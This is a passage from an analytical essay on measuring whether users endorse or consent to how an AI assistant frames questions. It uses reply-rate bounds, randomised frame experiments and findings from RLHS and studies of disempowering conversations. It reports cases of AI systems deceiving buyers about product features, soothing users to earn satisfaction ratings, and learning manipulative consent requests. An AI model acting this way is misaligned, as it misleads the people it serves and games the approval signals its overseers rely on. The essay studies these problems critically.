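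Later endorsement doesn't depend on the assistant's ability to describe itself, since the user judges the question. But someone has to save the conversation, wait, contact her again and show her a question she could have received instead, and many users won't reply.

Suppose 30% of users reply to a follow-up about (A), and 90% of those who reply endorse the question. Out of every 100 users, 27 endorse it, 3 don't, and 70 don't reply. The true endorsement rate is then between 27%, if none of the silent users endorse (A), and 97%, if all of them do. In general, if a share *r* of users reply and a share *e* of those endorse the question, true endorsement lies between *re* and *re* + (1 − *r*).

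A developer that reported "90% of users endorse this question" would leave out most of its users. If fewer than a third of the silent users endorsed (A), then fewer than half of all users did. The upper end of the range is also on the high side, since some of the silent users will have forgotten the question.

The range narrows when a larger share of users reply. If 80% replied and 90% of those endorsed (A), it would be 72% to 92%. Contacting more users without raising the reply rate would leave it at 27% to 97%, even with a million users.

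Silence is less of a problem for consent because the assistant can treat it as a refusal. If a user ignores a request to discuss (A), the assistant doesn't ask it. No similar default works for endorsement, because the assistant has already asked (A) by then.

Even if everyone replies, the endorsement rate for one frame is hard to interpret without another to compare it with. For example, 80% endorsement of (A) is a weaker result if 90% of a similar group endorse (C). A developer can compare two frames by assigning users to them at random, but it needs enough users to tell a real difference from chance.

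Suppose one frame's true endorsement rate is 80% and another's is 70%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists (5% significance). The usual approximation for the number of replies needed per frame is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. If only 30% of users replied, the developer would have to contact about 970 per frame, and those who replied might still differ from those who didn't. To distinguish 80% from 75%, the developer would need about 1,090 replies per frame. A company with millions of users could manage this, but the assistant can't do it within one conversation.

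The wording of a consent request is much easier to test. If 80% of users agree to the nine-in-ten request and 55% to the one-in-ten request, as in the earlier example, the same formula gives a sample of about 50 users per wording to detect the difference, and a developer would have their answers the same day.

### How much approval comes from the question received

Comparing endorsement rates doesn't show how much of the endorsement is adaptive. A two-question version of the experiment proposed earlier can reveal more.

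Suppose a developer randomly gives half its users (A) and the other half (B), "What would make it worth staying?" A month later it shows everyone both questions and asks which would have been better to start with, and everyone replies. Of the users who received (A), 85% prefer (A), compared with 20% of those who received (B).

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they answer. If the question people received had no effect on which question they preferred, about the same share of each group would choose (A). The 65-point gap is therefore due to the frame each group received, provided the groups are large enough to make chance negligible.

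The figures also limit how many people each explanation can cover:

| Out of 100 users | Fewest influenced by the question received | Most influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer (A) whichever question they receive | 20 | 5 |
| Prefer (B) whichever question they receive | 15 | 0 |
| Prefer the question they receive | 65 | 80 |
| Prefer the question they don't receive | 0 | 15 |

Some of the 65 to 80 users who prefer whichever question they receive may have learned something from it, but learning can't make all of them right. Suppose that for each of these users, one question was the better place to start. The questions were assigned at random, so about half of these users got the worse one and prefer it anyway. This means that about 32 to 40 of every 100 users give mistaken approval that came from the frame. The experiment can therefore detect substantial adaptive endorsement in the population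 without access to any user's thoughts.

It can't certify one person's approval. Suppose a user received (A) and now prefers it. Out of every 100 people, 85 would prefer (A) after receiving it, but only 5 to 20 of those 85 would also have preferred (A) after receiving (B). If we know nothing else about her, there is a 6% to 24% chance that her preference didn't depend on the question she got.

The assistant can't tell which group she belongs to, because that depends on what she would have said in March if she had received (B). Asking her (B) now would only show what she thinks after answering (A). Job applications she sent before the conversation could justify more trust in her approval, but the experiment doesn't include that evidence.

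Consent has the same limit, since tests of wording also describe groups.

### Predicting endorsement before asking

An assistant could predict the user's later verdict instead of waiting for it. Like consent, the prediction is available before the assistant asks the question, and it can cover people who would never reply to a follow-up.

Developers already train AI systems on people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they favour more likely. They usually judge an output straight away, so they have to guess how well its advice will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess.

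*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving evaluators simulated hindsight. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products whose features the customer can't see. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether a television has the resolution she needs. The evaluator judges the chatbot only after seeing this. Language models played both the customer and the evaluator during training.

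In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate judgments falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of them did. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
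| Satisfaction once buyers knew if the product was suitable (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The researchers measured regret by letting buyers return their purchases. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both chatbots, although one left people much worse off. This is good evidence for waiting to ask people for their judgment until they know how things turned out, or at least simulating the outcome first.

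It is weaker evidence for using predicted endorsement to choose questions. The chatbot's claims don't change whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues' theoretical argument also treats the customer's underlying preferences as fixed, so the claims don't change whether she wants 8K. Simulated hindsight removes the reward for misleading her about the television because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed.

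(A) might change what the user wants, and an accurate simulation of her verdict would include that change. Training on the verdict therefore has the same flaw as counting only her final preferences. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily, but training for her future satisfaction teaches it to soothe her worries about her health instead. She keeps eating badly and is truly satisfied, so even a perfect prediction of her satisfaction would not expose the problem.

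The same thing could happen in the experiment with (A) and (B). Of the people who received (A), 85% preferred it, and of those who received (B), 80% preferred (B). Suppose an open question such as (C) influences people less, and only 60% of those who receive it prefer it to the alternatives. An assistant that chose questions by predicted endorsement would ask everyone (A). Its developer would then see 85% approval and might conclude that users had no complaints.

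A developer could reduce this incentive by scoring each question on the verdicts of people who received a different one, since (A) can't sway people who never answered it. Scored this way, (A) gets 20% and (B) gets 15%, both much lower than before. But those people are judging a question they haven't tried, so their verdicts lack much of the experience that made later verdicts useful. They could answer the other question before judging it, though the one they answered first might still influence them.

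### What each test rewards

A developer who rewards an assistant for getting consent also creates a bad incentive. This training would favour the nine-in-ten request even if nobody intended to mislead anyone. The assistant might also learn to describe the assumption vaguely, to offer (A) beside a dull alternative, or to ask permission when people are tired.

The developer shouldn't reward agreement at all. It could instead check whether users, after reading the request, can say what (A) assumes, and make refusing as easy as accepting.

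Manipulating consent at least leaves evidence, since a reviewer can read the request a year later and see what it left out, or test another wording on new users. If an AI system manipulates a user's later endorsement, the only record may be a friendly question and a grateful reply, and the user, who is best placed to complain, no longer wants to.

Ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really theirs, or to actions that conflicted with their values. Severe cases involving false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

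They also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received *more* approval than average. The ratings differed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened:

- When people seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me", approval was well below average.
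- When people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, approval was still above average.

People may have approved in the second case because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. That would resemble adaptive endorsement, since the conversation that misled them also left them pleased with it.

The low ratings in the first case are less informative than they look, because the signs of harm often included expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it there. They couldn't find out how the same person would have rated a different reply. The ratings therefore show that approval at the time is a poor guide to harm, but not how many users would disapprove months later.

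Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant, such as making a value judgment on the user's behalf. An assistant could avoid such replies by directing the user back to her own values or by asking for her consent. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. If this holds for questions, ordinary training won't reliably teach an assistant to ask for consent, and developers will have to reward it deliberately.

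### What developers' documents ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a version of both tests. Anthropic says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The document also defines deception partly by consent, as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening.

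Both standards are at least partly about what a person *would* say, so an assistant can apply them during a conversation, but it has to predict her answer. The endorsement standard concerns how people rely on Claude rather than how Claude frames its questions, though it could reasonably extend to framing.

Anthropic's rule that Claude should never try to create a false impression through "deceptive framing" or "selective emphasis" applies more directly to framing. Anthropic also considers it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset her if she found out. Before asking (A), an assistant could consider how the user would react to "I'm assuming you want to leave." This quick check would catch deliberate steering. It would miss an honest mistake, because an assistant that thinks she wants to leave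 would expect her to agree.

Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not to ask more clarifying questions than necessary while carrying out simple tasks. "I have been thinking about leaving my job" is ambiguous, so a question is a sensible reply. But this guidance would permit any of (A), (B) and (C).

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024, including "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". These two can conflict, as in (A), because a question that seems to ask for clarification can also change what someone thinks she wants.

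In a post about a later update, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". If that standard also covered the assistant's own questions, it would rule out asking question (A) in order to sell job advertisements, but not asking it because the assistant had misread the user.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them, which requires no prediction about any one person. Among 1,000 people who say they have been thinking about leaving their jobs, some will have resigned already, some will be daydreaming and some will want encouragement to leave. (A) suits the last group, while (C) is at least tolerable for most of the others. A developer could replace the imaginary users with real ones by assigning the questions at random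 and asking the users for their verdicts a month later. If 30% replied, 1,000 users per question would be just enough to distinguish 80% endorsement from 70%.
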